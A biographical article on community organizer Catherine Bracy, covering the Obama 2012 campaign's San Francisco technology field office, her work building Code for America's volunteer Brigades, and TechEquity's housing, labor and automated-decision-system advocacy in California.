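# Catherine Bracy's career, from the Obama campaign's San Francisco technology office to TechEquity

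## From Harvard's Berkman Center to the Obama campaign's San Francisco office, 2002–2012

Catherine Bracy is an American community organizer who founded and runs TechEquity, a California research and advocacy group. She also wrote *World Eaters* (2025), a critique of venture capital. In 2025 and 2026, after more than a decade of organizing tech workers, she joined a dispute over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the property that its nonprofit must by law use for a public purpose.

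Much of that organizing belongs to civic technology, which is software and volunteer technical work intended to improve government services or public participation. Examples include a website where residents report broken streetlights and the work volunteers do to build it.

Community organizers recruit people to take charge of a problem themselves and keep them working on it. Barack Obama's two presidential campaigns relied heavily on this approach. According to the book *Groundbreakers*, they organized 2.2 million volunteers, many of whom took responsibility for their own neighborhoods months or even years before Election Day. Some organizing methods also work for software projects. In *Bringing Political Organizing Tactics to Civic Tech*, Code for America, the nonprofit Bracy joined in 2013, advised offering volunteers a mission they believe in and a firm deadline, since people will skip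 dinners with friends only if they know they won't have to do it forever.

A campaign field office turns this organizing into votes. Headquarters gives the office a list of voters worth contacting, and the office sends trained local volunteers to talk to them. The political scientists Joshua Darr and Matthew Levendusky examined where Democratic presidential campaigns placed their offices in 2004, 2008 and 2012. They estimated that an office raised turnout in its county by 0.4% and the Democratic share of the vote by about 1%, with larger effects in battleground states. An office cost about $21,000 on average, or nearly $50 for each extra vote. The San Francisco office that Bracy ran in 2012 was also called a field office, but it did quite different work.

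### From journalism to the internet

Bracy studied communication at Boston College, graduated in 2002 and wanted to be a journalist, but an internship at a Boston news station put her off. She told host Bridget Todd in *Big Tech and their responses to Black Lives Matter* (2020), an episode of the podcast There Are No Girls on the Internet, that she then settled on law school more or less because she had no better idea. She had not taken the entrance exam, so she looked for a year of work in a legal setting while she studied for it. She found what she calls "a very low-level admin role" at the Berkman Center for Internet & Society, a research center at Harvard Law School.

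Bracy's year at Berkman turned into about eight. She says she worked out there what had drawn her to journalism: she cared whether citizens could get the information they need to make decisions in a democracy, and in the 2000s that question was being contested on the internet. When she left in 2010, she was the center's administrative director, according to Code for America's staff biography, *Catherine Bracy*. That management job gave her a close view of the scholars' hopes.

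In *How Venture Capital Warps the World*, a 2025 interview with Justin Hendrix, Bracy recalled watching the rise of the social web up close, when she and her colleagues worried more about governments than about technology companies. They expected the internet to lower the barriers to making culture, earning a living and taking part in democracy. "We really believed that's what the internet would do," she said. She still thinks it could, but she now sees industry, not government, as the main obstacle. She gave both accounts long after the fact and as a critic of the industry, so she may remember the early years as more hopeful than they were. Her stated reason for staying is easier to believe because it fits her next job.

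She took that job after finishing a master's degree in public policy at the University of Texas at Austin in 2011. The same year, she ran the Knight Foundation's News Challenge, a competition that, in the words of Chartwell Speakers' *Catherine Bracy Keynote Speaker*, existed "to fund digital innovation in journalism." The evidence for this period is thin, mostly biographies that her employers and speaking agency published, which give titles and dates but little detail about what she did.

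She next worked for Obama for America, the president's re-election campaign. Some online profiles wrongly place her in the Obama administration. A campaign committee is a private political organization, and working for one does not make a person a government official. TechEquity Collaborative's biography, *Catherine Bracy*, correctly lists her as director of the campaign's technology field office.

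Introducing Bracy on the podcast, Todd claimed that she designed Obama's technology policy. Bracy did not make that claim herself, and neither Code for America nor Chartwell Speakers lists the credential, though both had every reason to advertise it. Both say she recruited technologists to help the campaign, which is very different from writing policy. The claim should be dropped unless better evidence supports it.

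### How the technology field office worked

The campaign had wasted a lot of skill in 2008. Slate's *The Obama IPO* describes how Derek Dukes, Yahoo's sixth employee, volunteered at Obama's San Francisco office that year and recognized many other volunteers from the technology industry. Organizers had them phone voters in battleground states, and assigned Dukes data entry after someone noticed he was good with computers.

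In February 2012 the campaign announced a technology field office in San Francisco. Its deputy press secretary, Katie Hogan, said in a statement quoted in CBS News's *Obama campaign opens tech field office in San Francisco* that the campaign would provide "tools and space" for supporters in the technology community to help extend its website and mobile apps. She told CNNMoney that she also hoped for "whole new ideas we haven't even thought of yet." At that point the office had one paid employee. It did not have much of a plan, as Marketplace's *Barack Obama has a posse* (2012) noted with some amusement. Bracy was also frank about this, telling Roger Hu, an engineer she was recruiting that March, "It's an experiment." Hu's *Technology field offices* (2012) is the fullest first-hand account of what followed.

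The office shared a suite with a social media start-up in SoMa, a district full of technology companies. Before it opened, Bracy had approached prominent people at local companies, including Craigslist and Google, according to Mother Jones' *Meet Obama's Digital Gurus* (2012). KQED reported that more than 200 people came to the launch party, including Craigslist founder Craig Newmark.

Unlike ordinary field offices, which welcome anyone who walks in, the San Francisco office turned walk-ins away. Volunteers had to show advanced skill in writing and designing software before they could book regular shifts. Hu says the campaign expected each volunteer to work 5 to 10 hours a week, few enough to fit around a full-time job.

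Before starting, a volunteer signed a 10-page agreement. Under its terms, Obama for America owned everything the volunteer made, and the volunteer received no employee benefits and had to keep confidential matters private. Hu summarized this as meaning that he would not be paid for the work or own it. He returned the document within 10 minutes.

The campaign had a practical reason for the paperwork. In 2008 a field organizer in Georgia, Aharon Wasserman, and a volunteer wrote a program that automated their reports to headquarters. Afterwards they and a third colleague turned it into a company, National Field, and by 2012 the re-election campaign was a client. Wasserman told Slate that the question of who owned the software "never came up." The San Francisco agreement put the answer in writing, but it might not have held up in court. Michael Toner, who had been general counsel to George W.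 Bush's first presidential campaign, told Slate that such agreements are hard to enforce without payment or other valuable consideration, so a volunteer with a commercially useful idea could probably have left and taken it with them.

The office had a tiny staff. Mother Jones gives Bracy's title as "community outreach lead", while Code for America's biography gives it as "product manager and director". Hu describes her as one of the people assigned to manage the office and says she did the recruiting. Angus Durocher handled the engineering. He had been a lead engineer at YouTube before Google bought it in 2006 and had then worked on Obama's 2008 campaign in New Mexico. He called himself the "one lonely engineer" and stayed each night until the last volunteer went home, often with a baseball game on. A staff directory, *Obama 2012* (2012), lists a third person at the office, Carrie Crespo,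 whose background was in public relations.

The team at the Chicago headquarters hoped to assign San Francisco whole projects rather than small pieces of work. Volunteers in San Francisco designed and wrote the software. Bracy and Durocher directed its development and testing, then handed the finished project to Chicago.

### What the volunteers built

Many of the projects were small. Hu worked on the voting engine for "Runway to Win," a contest in which amateur designers submitted T-shirts and the campaign's store sold the top three. He also worked on a "translation" tool that turned statements by Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, into what the campaign took to be their more conservative meaning. Other volunteers built applications showing the effects of the 2009 economic stimulus and the health care law.

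Hu thought Trip Planner was perhaps the office's most significant contribution, and it is the best example of how well the arrangement could work. Two volunteers, Marc Love and Johnvey Hwang, built it with many others. California was safe for Obama, so volunteers there could do more good by knocking on doors in Nevada, and the campaign sent thousands of emails asking Californians to go. Trip Planner addressed the problem that people willing to spend a weekend in Reno still needed a way to get there and somewhere to sleep. Campaign staff had been offering to arrange this themselves. One email, which ProPublica archived as *This weekend lend a hand in Pennsylvania*, promised travelers to North Carolina help finding a carpool and, if the campaign could arrange it, a supporter's spare room or couch.

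Trip Planner let supporters do the matching themselves. After signing up for a trip, a volunteer could use the site to find or offer rides and places to stay. Once she arrived, an ordinary field office put her to work.

Organizers on the other side of the country used the San Francisco volunteers' tool in the last two months of the race. In an email that ProPublica collected under the title *Come to New Hampshire on Saturday*, a campaign official in Pennsylvania invited supporters in Delaware to cross the state line and told them that signing up would take them to the "OFA Trip Planner," a new tool for carpools and rides. Neither Hu nor the emails give the number of people who found rides through it, and Hu thought later campaigns could improve on the tool.

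### How much the office mattered

Bracy's biographies on her publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Catherine Bracy*, and at Code for America both call the office "the first of its kind in American political history." Because the wording is identical, they should probably count as one claim. The claim holds up reasonably well. KQED's reporter also called the office a first-time effort to recruit the technology community into a presidential campaign. Programmers had been joining campaigns for years, and a good many went to work for the Democratic candidates Howard Dean and Wesley Clark in 2004, but giving volunteers their own office for writing software was new.

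In the spring of 2012, Slate found people around the campaign openly optimistic that their technical innovations would affect the outcome. Bracy was much less optimistic four years later, when Matthew Artz of the *San Jose Mercury News* was asking why Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign had no office like Obama's in San Francisco. She told him that these operations take a lot of effort to run and that their work would never be "the difference between winning and losing an election," in a passage reprinted in *Why Doesn't Hillary Clinton Have an Army of Volunteer Techies?* (Delany, 2016).

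Her testimony is strong because nobody had more to gain than she did from giving the opposite answer. She did have some reason to be modest, since a former Obama staff member would probably not have wanted to suggest in August 2016 that Clinton was missing something vital. But other evidence supports her answer.

The engineers at headquarters worked 14-hour days, six or seven days a week, according to The Atlantic's post-election account, *How a dream team of engineers* (2012). Matching the hours of one such engineer would have taken about 8 to 20 San Francisco volunteers working 5 to 10 hours a week each, not counting the time Bracy and Durocher spent coordinating them.

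The post-election accounts also barely mention the office. The Atlantic's article covers the campaign's software in detail, including Narwhal, which joined up the data on voters and volunteers; Dashboard, the online organizing tool; and the programs for phone calls and Facebook. It credits the staff in Chicago and never mentions the San Francisco office, Bracy or Trip Planner. In the Los Angeles Times, *Former Obama campaign staffers parlay innovations into start-ups* (2013) identified the Chicago headquarters as the place where the campaign had incubated new companies. When members of the technology team gave a talk in San Francisco in January 2013, Rebecca Bowe's report, *Machine politics* (2013), gave the local office half a sentence. This lack of coverage is weak evidence that the office was unimportant, because reporters tend to write about the people in charge, and Mother Jones added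 Bracy to its list of Obama's digital staff only after readers complained that it had left out the women. Still, it would be odd for all of these writers to have missed something decisive.

Research on campaign staffing suggests why the office's effect was limited. In *Prototype Politics* (2016), Daniel Kreiss traced the careers of people who held technology, digital media, data and analytics jobs on presidential campaigns. He counted 342 on Obama's 2012 campaign and 87 on Romney's. Of the 342, only 48 had come mainly from technology or data analytics, while 73 had come from campaigns and party politics. Kreiss argues that innovation happens when people bring skills into a new field and work with people who already know it. Obama's campaign manager, Jim Messina, said he had taken advice from Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, to hire smart people and not political ones. Kreiss thinks this advice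 badly undersells the campaign veterans and credits the newcomers with more than they could have done alone.

Kreiss was writing about paid staff, but the argument also applies to volunteers. The San Francisco office had many skilled people from industry but very few who knew campaigns. Durocher knew both fields, but there was a limit to how much one engineer could explain.

The gap caused serious problems even in Chicago, where the teams worked in the same building. The first version of Dashboard, due in August 2011, was too poor to show to anyone. By February 2012, people on the field and digital teams wanted to replace the whole technology team, which had spent part of its time on tools that organizers turned out not to need. Relations later improved, helped by a weekly night of drinks, and near the end some of the digital team's designers moved in with the engineers to get work done faster.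 Volunteers in another city could not join the drinks or sit with the engineers.

Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign is the best evidence for a more favorable view of volunteer programmers. His supporters built the campaign's events page and an app that spread its messages on Facebook and Twitter. His digital director, Kenneth Pennington, told Artz that volunteers contributed to nearly all of the campaign's technology. They had no office, organized on Reddit, and dealt directly with senior staff. Some worked such "ridiculous" hours that the campaign ended up paying them.

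## Organizing volunteers at Code for America, 2013–2016

In January 2013, Bracy joined Code for America, a San Francisco nonprofit that Jennifer Pahlka had founded in 2009 to improve how governments build and use software. Its first program was a fellowship that sent small teams of technologists to work with a city for a year. In 2012 it added a volunteer program, the Brigade, paid for partly out of a $1.5 million grant from Google, according to Government Technology's *Code for America's Quest to Save the Brigades*. The volunteers Bracy organized there had no set end date, unlike the Obama campaign's volunteers, who could stop after the election.

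Bracy started with the international programs. By the time she gave a TED talk later that year, she was director of community organizing, responsible for the volunteers at home and the partner organizations abroad. She then joined the senior leadership team and oversaw every public-facing program, according to the speaker biography in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Rebuilding Citizenship for the Twenty-first Century*. *Welcoming Catherine Bracy*, the research institute Data & Society's 2016 announcement that she was joining its board, gives her last title as senior director of partnerships and ecosystem. The title doesn't make clear what "ecosystem" covered, but a profile on The Org, a business directory, says her work included trying to influence the market for software sold to governments. Code for America's own page about her lists no title later than director, so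 the later title rests on biographies that she probably supplied, though there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

### How a Brigade works

A Brigade is a local group of volunteers who build tools with or for their city. The name refers to the volunteer fire brigade that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1736. Members include government staff, technologists, designers and community organizers, according to *An Open Letter to the Code for America Brigades* (2016) by Nicole Neditch, who by then ran the network, and Pahlka. Code for America's *The 2019 Brigade Network Census in Review* reported that more than a quarter of participants did not work in technology. The groups met regularly, often weekly, and chose their own projects.

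Oakland's Brigade, OpenOakland, for example, adapted a project that began in Honolulu. The city of Honolulu had asked three Code for America fellows to rebuild its website, which had tens of thousands of pages, too many to rebuild in the few months they had. They built Honolulu Answers, a simple search page that returned plain-language answers to residents' questions. Residents wrote most of the answers in one Saturday afternoon, at a "write-a-thon" held by the fellows. The code was free to reuse, and in June 2013 volunteers in Oakland turned it into Oakland Answers and held their own write-a-thon with residents and city staff. Bracy, who lived in Oakland, wrote a few of the answers.

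Other Brigades did different work. Code for Miami won $100,000 from the Knight Foundation to set up a group to test whether online government services worked for their users. In Philadelphia, volunteers made tools to help planners lay out better bike routes. Some Brigades also led to government jobs. Anchorage, for example, hired its Brigade captain, Brendan Babb, as its first chief innovation officer. These examples come from Neditch and Pahlka's letter thanking the volunteers, which naturally focused on successes.

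The national office supplied a tool kit for starting a group, a small stipend for meetings and, for many groups, the "Code for" name. It later became the fiscal sponsor for groups that needed one, handling the financial oversight that a small volunteer group could not manage alone. Captains did most of the remaining work in their spare time, looking after data and apps, coaching volunteers, dealing with city officials and raising money.

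A brigade captain's job had no end date, unlike a campaign volunteer's. OpenOakland's two captains, Steven Spiker and Eddie Tejeda, stepped down after more than four years, saying they were burned out. Birmingham's captain, Tait Wayland, thought nobody should hold the post for more than two or three years, according to Government Technology's *Code for America Brigades Hit 'Hard Times'*.

### Partners abroad and a standard for city governments

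Bracy also founded Code for All, which linked Code for America with independent organizations in other countries that had adopted a similar approach. Code for Mexico City was an early partner. Code for America also opened its own Brigades abroad, separate from Code for All, starting with cities in Poland, Japan and Ireland. Chartwell Speakers calls Code for All "Code for America's international partnership program," while Data & Society calls it a global network with partners on six continents. Both descriptions are fair, since Code for America's program grew into a network in which it was one member among many.

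Her other project was a guide for governments. Data & Society credits her with a framework for increasing public participation that cities across the country adopted, but names none of the cities. The framework is probably Code for America's Engagement Standard, which UXPA Magazine's *Engaging Citizens* (2015) sets out without naming its author. The standard has five parts, arranged as a funnel:

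- **Reach:** decide whom you are trying to involve, and look especially for people whose voices are missing.
- **Channels:** meet those people in the places they already use, online and off.
- **Information:** tell them what they need to know in language they can follow.
- **Productive actions:** give them something concrete to do that can affect the outcome.
- **Feedback loops:** show them what their effort changed.

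A government can reach many people and still achieve very little. A reviewer in UXPA Magazine used the standard to rank eight ways of involving the public. Facebook came first for channels, because so many people already use it, but last for productive actions and feedback, and last overall. Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money, came first overall. Residents take part from the first brainstorming session, officials check what each idea would cost, and the city has already set the money aside. The rankings are one reviewer's judgment, but they show that the standard rewards participation that changes a decision.

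### The TED talk

Bracy made the public case for this work in *Why good hackers make good citizens*, a talk she gave at TEDCity2.0 in 2013, which TED published in February 2014. She defined hacking as "any amateur innovation on an existing system," a broader meaning than the usual image of a criminal or a bored teenager suggests. By this definition, Benjamin Franklin was a hacker, and hacking does not require programming. She argued that citizens who see a problem in their city can fix it themselves instead of complaining, that cities with too little money get extra help, and that people who have helped build part of their government come to trust it more.

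Her most dramatic example came from Mexico, where the lower house of Congress had signed a two-year, $9.3 million contract for an app to help legislators track bills. Programmers thought the price outrageous for something so simple, so they announced a contest to build a better app in 10 days, with a prize of $9,300. Entrants submitted 173 apps, the organizers presented five to Congress, and the legislature's contract was canceled. Bracy called the prize "10,000 times cheaper" than the contract, though by her own figures it was 1,000 times cheaper.

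A bigger problem with the comparison is that a prize pays only for the winning entry, while everyone else works for nothing, and a two-year contract may cover upkeep that a 10-day contest does not. To show that the apps had lasted, Bracy said the five were "still in the app store today," which is weak evidence that any legislator used them. This was a general weakness of the field. By 2016 Neditch and Pahlka were conceding that there were "too many apps that don't end up serving" their intended purposes or people.

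The example also fits her argument less well than she suggested, because the contest was itself a kind of protest. Bracy praised the programmers for issuing a challenge "instead of taking to the streets," and she presented building as an alternative to voting, petitioning and protesting. But the contest worked because the cheap apps embarrassed a legislature in public. Bracy did not explain in the talk why officials had agreed to pay so much, or what citizens should do when officials are not embarrassed.

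### How many volunteers there were

Data & Society says Bracy grew the Brigade program into a network of over 50,000 volunteers in more than 80 US cities. TechEquity Collaborative and Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights use almost the same words, so the three accounts amount to one claim.

The reported number of cities is fairly well supported. In her TED talk, Bracy counted 31 Brigades in the United States. In a June 2014 email to members, which Southard (2014) forwarded to a local mailing list as *Complete our membership survey*, she put the total at 81, including 22 in six other countries. That leaves 59 in the United States, nearly double the earlier number in under a year. Neditch and Pahlka gave the figure as 80 US cities in 2016, after Bracy had left. She was not responsible for all of the growth, because many of the local groups were older than Code for America, which invited them to join.

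The figure of 50,000 volunteers is much less certain. Bracy's 2014 email put the membership at just over 4,600 worldwide, or about 57 people per Brigade. Ten months later the figure was 16,000, according to *Jennifer Pahlka, founder of Code for America, talks 'civic hacking'* (O'Brien, 2015). *Aligning Around a Shared Vision and Taking Civic Tech to Scale* (Neditch, 2016) says the network had "activated" more than 50,000 volunteers since 2012, in a sentence that also covers groups outside the United States. Yet Code for America's *Strengthening the National Brigade Network*, written when there were 77 Brigades, describes a network of 25,000.

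All of these could be true if they count different things. "Activated" might cover anyone who came to one meeting. The biographies instead describe a network of 50,000 people, which sounds like a membership. Attendance figures make a membership that large hard to believe. *Civic Tech Sees Strong Growth Despite Disunity, Report Says*, in Government Technology, gives city figures that add up to about 41,500 RSVPs between 2013 and 2015 for the ten cities with the most civic technology events on the website Meetup. That total counts regulars again at every meeting and includes many events that had nothing to do with a Brigade, though some groups will have organized elsewhere.

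Data & Society says that the Brigade was responsible for 64% of the total growth in the country's civic technology community during Bracy's tenure. Podchaser, a podcast directory, uses identical wording, so the claim probably comes from a biography Bracy provided. Neither says what was growing or how anyone measured it, and nobody seems to have published the calculation.

The most likely source is a 2016 study by the Omidyar Network, a funder of Code for America, and Purpose, a firm that advises social movements. Researchers searched Meetup for terms such as "open data" and "govtech" and found 609 events in 2013 and 1,645 in 2015. Neditch, citing the study, says Brigades organized 63% of all civic technology events on the site. The same data could also have produced a share of growth. If Brigades accounted for about 660 of the 1,036 additional events, their share would be 64%, and the years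 match Bracy's time at Code for America. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the figure measures only listings on one website. A Brigade that began advertising its existing meetings on Meetup would have counted as growth.

### Why she left

Government Technology and Chartwell Speakers say Bracy left Code for America in 2015, but Nonprofit Quarterly said in 2017 that she had left the previous year to co-found TechEquity. The 2015 date is more likely, because Government Technology kept it after updating its article with clarifications from Code for America, which would have known when she left.

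In her 2020 interview on There Are No Girls on the Internet, Bracy gave one of her reasons for leaving but not the others. She said Code for America concentrated on the administration of government and "didn't deal at all with sort of political power or equity issues." She said that "we" had stayed away from those subjects and had "our head in the sand a little bit." Code for America was short of money in 2015 because it had increased its spending in expectation of funding that never came, and it stopped paying the Brigades' stipends. No account connects the shortfall with her departure.

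Her TED talk supports her point about power. In it, she describes city officials as delighted partners and never considers that they might disagree with residents about what a city should do. Volunteers working on those terms can't do much to lower rents, though they can rewrite a confusing page about rent assistance. Many may have been content with that kind of work. In a 2016 survey of the Brigades' leadership teams, 92% said they kept coming back to improve how government services worked in their community.

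Her charge about equity is harder to sustain. In her 2014 survey email, she wrote that civic technology "doesn't work unless it works for everyone," and asked who was taking part so that the program could become more inclusive. Code for America does not appear to have answered her criticism directly. Neditch and Pahlka's letter comes closest to giving its side. In it, they admit that the organization had struggled to design participation for "the greatest inclusion and impact." Their remedy was to concentrate on services that poor people depend on, beginning with GetCalFresh, which helps Californians apply for food stamps, followed by job training and criminal justice.

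That is a serious commitment to equity, but it is still administration, because helping people claim a benefit is different from campaigning over who should qualify for it. The letter also listed civic engagement, the area Bracy had built, among those that Code for America would leave to partner organizations.

Code for America continued to sponsor the Brigades for about seven years after Bracy left. By 2022 the program had 14 full-time employees and a budget of more than $3 million, according to StateScoop's *Cut loose, Code for America's former local brigades look to regroup*. In February 2023 Code for America told the roughly 60 remaining chapters that it would stop sponsoring them and that those with "Code for" in their names would have to change them. In *Reflections on the Brigade Network's Next Chapter*, Code for America attributed the decision to the difficulty of raising money for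 a volunteer network and the pull between two "fundamentally different missions," supporting local groups and building services for governments.

Em Burnett, whom Code for America had laid off from the Brigade program that year, told StateScoop that the decision was "not crazy," because the relationship had long been fraught. Groups in 16 cities, including Boston and Seattle, soon joined a new umbrella organization, the Alliance for Civic Technologists. One of its organizers, Christopher Whitaker, said it would not build any products and would exist only to support the volunteers.

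## Building TechEquity, 2016 onward

Bracy left Code for America wanting to work on political power and inequality. She was at home in Oakland when she read that Uber was buying the old Sears building across the street and would bring 2,500 employees there. "I'll admit my initial reaction was one of dread," she said in an interview that TechFunnel reposted. Watching her neighbors protest gave her the idea for TechEquity, which she founded in 2016, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safeguards for Tech's Shadow Workforce*. Uber sold the building in 2017 without moving in.

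It isn't clear whether Bracy had a co-founder. TechEquity Collaborative's biography calls her the founder, Nonprofit Quarterly calls her a co-founder, and Data & Society uses both words on one page. None of the three names another founder. Bracy used the phrase "when I founded TechEquity" in 2020, so "founder" is the safer word. The MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago philanthropy, has funded the group.

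In 2017, after Donald Trump's inauguration, Bracy also helped launch Tech Resistance, an effort to rally what she called the tech world's silent majority. Tech workers were already protesting Trump's immigration order, and she told Nonprofit Quarterly that they had nobody to speak for them. She had known that people in the industry liked civic projects, but after the election she was surprised by how many were willing to challenge people in power.

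### Organizing people who are comfortable

Bracy explained TechEquity's theory of change on There Are No Girls on the Internet in 2020. The theory starts from the premise that tech companies have to answer to their employees. TechEquity would first help those employees understand people whose lives were unlike their own. Bracy gave the example of a company that writes route-planning software for UPS drivers. The company sells the software to the driver's boss and may never talk to a driver, so nobody there learns that the new schedule keeps him from picking up his kids. With that understanding, employees could organize, propose a better way of doing business, and take jobs at companies that adopted it. Executives would then face different incentives, even if they never changed their minds. Bracy called this a hypothesis the group was still testing, with promising results so far.

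Bracy preferred cooperation to confrontation. Much of the organizing she had seen in tech was "very antagonistic," and though she thought that had a place, she also wanted people to be able to treat inequality as a shared problem and build alternatives. She traced this preference partly to growing up with a black father and a white mother, who married in 1971, and feeling that she always had to bring two sides together.

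She also had a practical reason. Organizers usually begin with the people a problem hurts most, because those people already have a motive to act. Bracy was recruiting people who were "at a remove from the pain," and the richer they were, the more removed they were. They readily understood that a broken service hurts people and that somebody should fix it. They had more trouble seeing the structural causes, and shaming them for their own part in those causes did not get them to do anything useful. Some of the people she was trying to organize, who had nontechnical jobs at companies like Google, would tell her they weren't tech workers.

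Bracy never thought that pressure from employees would be enough. She had "a beef" with activists who spent their energy trying to get Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to behave differently. She said the activists should have been "banging down the doors" of every member of Congress and asking each one how they planned to regulate companies like Facebook.

The events of that summer gave her theory mixed support. Facebook's employees walked out over a Trump post about shooting looters, but Zuckerberg still declined to remove it. Todd, the podcast's host, credited Amazon's employees with more success, noting that the company stopped selling facial recognition to police only after employees objected in a letter. But Amazon did so during nationwide protests against police violence, so it is hard to know how much the letter mattered.

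### Proposition 15

California's 2020 ballot offered a better test, because companies could take a public position on a specific policy. Since 1978 the state has taxed property according to its purchase price, with increases of no more than 2% a year until it changes hands. A company that bought its land decades ago can pay far less tax than a newer company next door. Proposition 15 would have taxed most commercial and industrial property at its current market value. It would have exempted homes, farmland and owners with $3 million or less in commercial property. The state's legislative analyst expected it to raise between $6.5 billion and $11.5 billion a year for schools and local governments.

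TechEquity had worked in the coalition behind the measure for more than two years. Bracy thought supporting it would be "a no-brainer" for tech companies, because the existing rule favors older corporations over newer ones.

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, tech companies promised tens of millions of dollars to racial equity organizations. Bracy responded in a June article for TechCrunch, which TechEquity republished as *Tech companies* (2020). She welcomed the money but was cynical about what it meant. She argued that the property tax rule had deprived schools and public services of money for four decades, and that Black and brown communities had suffered most. She asked companies to endorse legislation, let the groups they funded spend the money on advocacy, and appoint more diverse executives.

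By then just one tech company, the delivery firm Postmates, had endorsed the measure. Most of the others said they did not get involved in that kind of thing. Bracy reported that they feared bad publicity and did not want to alienate policymakers. She told Todd that the measure would have helped the industry, and that she could explain the companies' reluctance only as a sign of how deeply entrenched white supremacy was. But the companies' own reasons seem to explain most of it. The benefit to any one company was modest and uncertain, companies that had long owned their offices would have paid more, and an endorsement would have annoyed other businesses, while staying silent carried little risk.

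Voters rejected Proposition 15 that November by about 52% to 48%. The margin was narrow enough that more support from the wealthy tech industry might have mattered, though it is unclear whether its endorsements would have won voters over or put them off.

Bracy's article also said that TechEquity had found a company would take a political position only if its executives agreed. This is a problem for her own theory, because employees could press for an endorsement but the decision stayed with executives, whom she considered the hardest people to reach. She had done much better with employees acting as citizens. In 2019, she wrote, TechEquity's tech workers helped to pass "the biggest expansion of tenant protections in America." That is her own account of her group's influence, and many other organizations worked on tenant protections that year. Still, the workers were lobbying legislators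 and did not need their employers to do anything.

### Why housing and labor

The Uber plan had raised the two issues TechEquity came to focus on, housing and jobs. An office with 2,500 well-paid employees can push up rents for neighbors who will never work there, and neighbors who do find work in the tech industry may get it on worse terms. Bracy said the industry was driving "inequality and displacement." Most people would feel these effects through their housing and jobs.

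Bracy thought that companies were spending money on housing while avoiding politics. Google, Apple and Facebook announced commitments totaling $4.5 billion in 2019, but she objected that much of this was land not zoned for homes. She argued that the land was of little use without a campaign to change the zoning. She could find only one company funding that kind of campaign, the payments firm Stripe, which had given $1 million to the advocacy group California YIMBY.

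TechEquity's main research on labor is the Contract Worker Disparity Project. Tech companies rely on many workers who are employed by staffing agencies or other contractors, a group the MacArthur Foundation calls a "shadow workforce." TechEquity's first theory fits these workers less well, because a company has much less need to answer to another firm's employees. Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice, praised TechEquity for amplifying the voices of contract workers and tenants so that they could fight for their own rights. This approach is closer to ordinary organizing, which starts with the people who have been hurt.

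TechEquity also changed how it described itself. Its early biography of Bracy said the group "mobilizes tech workers and companies." By 2025 it had dropped "Collaborative" from its name, and her biography for a National Fair Housing Alliance event described its "research and advocacy" on the tech industry's products and practices. TechEquity's *Press Room* page lists its methods as research and education, policy and regulation, and implementation and enforcement. It lists its subjects as housing, labor and "People-First AI."

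The third subject grew out of the other two, since landlords and employers were both using software to judge people. Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechEquity* entry lists a project called Screened Out of Housing, about the software landlords use to screen tenants.

### The fight over AB 1018

TechEquity's most ambitious attempt to regulate such software was Assembly Bill 1018, introduced by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon who had introduced versions of it in previous sessions. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that helps shape it and lobbies for it. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) names the Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity's affiliate, TechEquity Action, as the bill's sponsors.

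The bill covered automated decision systems, which are programs that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. CalMatters (2025) described what the 2025 version would have required when a business or government agency used one for an important decision, such as whether to hire someone or rent them an apartment:

- The business or agency had to tell the person that it was using the system.
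- The person could appeal, and could have a mistake put right within 30 days.
- The system's developer had to test it for bias and other problems, or face fines of up to $25,000 per violation.
- From 2030, developers would also have needed outside audits.

The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) counted 48 organizations behind a letter of support. The bill had more than 70 opponents, including hospitals, technology companies, venture capital firms and the body that makes policy for the state's courts. Samantha Gordon, TechEquity's chief program officer, said she had never seen so many lobbyists trying to kill an AI bill. On September 12, with the session about to end, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. Gordon thought it could have passed but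 said its backers wanted time to work with Governor Gavin Newsom.

The opponents' main argument was that the bill reached too far and would cost too much. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, told senators that a bill supposedly about high-risk systems "regulates even lower risk applications" in every industry, for small and large businesses alike. The courts' policy body estimated the cost to the state at up to $300 million a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with a May report by the state's technology department, which concluded that no state agency used a high-risk automated system. However, the courts specifically feared losing the tools that judges use to assess the risk of releasing people before trial.

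Gordon replied that the two sides disagreed about "whether or not these tools should face basic scrutiny," by which she meant testing them and telling the public about their use. She added that polls showed Americans wanted strong laws. Her reply described the principle fairly, but it did not address the cost or say which low-risk tools the bill should exempt. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who has audited algorithms for discrimination, made a stronger case for disclosure, arguing that a renter who doesn't know a program rejected her cannot contest the decision. Raji also doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

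Bauer-Kahan brought the bill back in 2026 in a much smaller form. According to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from the Orange County Business Council, the new version dropped the impact assessments and outside audits. Developers would mainly have to supply instructions and technical information. People would generally learn about the system, and be able to challenge the result, only when a decision went against them. Gordon had called testing and disclosure basic scrutiny, but the new version dropped the testing and kept only part of the disclosure.

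The business council called the concessions "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed, because the bill still added a set of state rules and the risk of lawsuits. Cutting the most expensive duties had addressed much of the objection about cost, so at least some opponents evidently did not want any California law of this kind.

On August 30 the bill became eligible for a vote by the full Senate, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026). The Senate did not pass it before the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

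### What the unions won

Unions had more success with narrower bills about work. Their first attempt, Senate Bill 7 of 2025, would have required employers to give notice before using automated systems in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools," HR Dive reported. His reasons resembled the case against AB 1018. Another bill that year, AB 1331, would have limited surveillance of workers in places such as locker rooms and break rooms, but it failed in the legislature.

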